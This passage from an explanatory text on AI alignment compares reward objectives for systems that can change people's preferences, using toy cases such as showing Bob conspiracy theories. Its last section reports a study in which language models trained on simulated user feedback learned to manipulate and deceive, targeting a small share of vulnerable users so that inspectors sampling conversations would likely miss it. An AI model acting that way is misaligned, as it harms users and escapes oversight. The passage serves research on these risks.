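|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the person's own at that step | show conspiracy theories | do nothing |
| Final reward | the one they have at the end | show conspiracy theories | encourage poetry until the last step |
| Initial reward | the one they had at the start | do nothing | encourage poetry |
| Natural shifts | the one they would have had at that step if the system had done nothing | do nothing | encourage poetry |
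| Constrained real-time reward | their own at that step, but the system must not alter how it develops | do nothing | do nothing |
| Myopic reward | their own at that step, ignoring later steps | do nothing | encourage poetry |
| Privileged reward | one that the designer picks | depends on the choice | depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | all of them, and none may rate the policy below doing nothing | do nothing | do nothing |

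Real-time reward can even favour an action the person never wants. Suppose that in their first state they rate doing nothing at 5 and being influenced at 0, and in their second state they rate these at 25 and 20. Influencing them moves them to the second state. Over two steps, doing nothing earns $5+5=10$, while influencing them once and then doing nothing earns $0+25=25$. The system therefore influences them, although both reward functions rate doing nothing 5 higher. This is an example of sacrificing reward with certainty, which riggable learning processes can lead an agent to do.

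Final reward is even more permissive, because it makes manipulating Bob worthwhile even if there is only one step. Bob has already become a conspiracy theorist when he gives the score. Initial reward removes that incentive but can lock people into their first opinions. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist and later drifts away from those beliefs, the system will pull him back to them. Myopic reward can favour clickbait, which pleases a reader now but loses their trust later. A privileged reward works if the designer picks the right one, but picking the right reward is the original problem.

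The two cautious objectives are very restrictive. Both rule out nudging Diana, and constrained real-time reward leaves the system inactive in most of the examples. ParetoUD does let the system help someone who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, because every version of that person agrees that staying stuck is worst. If the versions disagree more strongly, ParetoUD may only allow the system to do nothing.

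### What the counterfactual construction recommends

Real-time reward is a riggable learning process. After each run, it gives the agent a reward function that scores every step by the state the person was actually in, and the agent can affect that state. We can therefore apply the counterfactual construction to it, with doing nothing as the default. If the designer's model of Bob is the only possible environment, the agent then maximises

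$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_t\sum_\theta P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\text{do nothing})\,R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Bigr],$$

which is exactly the natural-shifts objective.

For Bob the result seems right. If he starts in his natural state, he would stay there if the system did nothing, so the agent scores every step by his natural reward function and never shows him conspiracy theories. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the agent shows him one more conspiracy theory, because doing nothing can't change his opinion at the first step. After that, the agent scores its actions by the natural opinions he would have returned to if it had done nothing, so it stops showing him conspiracy theories.

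Derek would have stayed ambitious under the default, so the agent encourages him to become a poet and keeps encouraging him even after he has come to hate it and rates each step at −10. His unhappiness doesn't change the agent's reward function, because it wouldn't have occurred under the default. The agent gains nothing from the change in Derek's preferences itself, which is a side effect of making him a poet. Uninfluenceable learning prevents the agent's actions from changing its reward function, but not from changing the person's preferences.

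Diana would have stayed tired, so the agent never nudges her. If the default included a few weeks of exercise, the agent might nudge her.

Changing preferences don't rule out a fixed reward function in the mathematical sense. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* proves that once a designer has decided how to score whole runs, one fixed reward function on complete histories can express that decision. The paper also questions whether there is a single correct decision to discover. To find one, we would need a perfect model of people's biases, or people who could judge with full information and no bias. If no single decision is correct, an uninfluenceable agent learns a fact that the designer chose as the standard, and learning more about people won't show whether the designer should have chosen a different one.

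### Language models trained on user feedback

Developers often train language models on people's judgements of the models' replies. By the time people judge a reply, it may already have persuaded them, so *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares this kind of training to final reward. A model trained this way can get more reward by flattering people, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

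In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs-up, in settings modelled on practical use. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. Even if only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

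Such behaviour can be hard to notice. If 2% of users are vulnerable and an inspector reads one conversation from each of 50 randomly chosen users, the sample has a 36% chance of containing no vulnerable users.

In this training, the thumbs-up plays the same role as the paper on which an agent can write its own reward. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can find ways to exploit this, and that the agent can benefit without influencing most people. It is good evidence against treating user feedback as an independent fact about what users want. But the models maximised the feedback itself instead of inferring a hidden reward from it, so the experiment doesn't show how a CIRL agent or a counterfactual agent would have behaved.

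Because the users were simulated, the experiment also can't show how often real people would respond the same way, or whether manipulation would change what they want or only what they report. As in Everitt and Hutter's drug example, an accurate model of feedback is enough only if users' real wishes stay the same. If users come to want the flattery, the designer still has to decide whether to count their earlier or later preferences.
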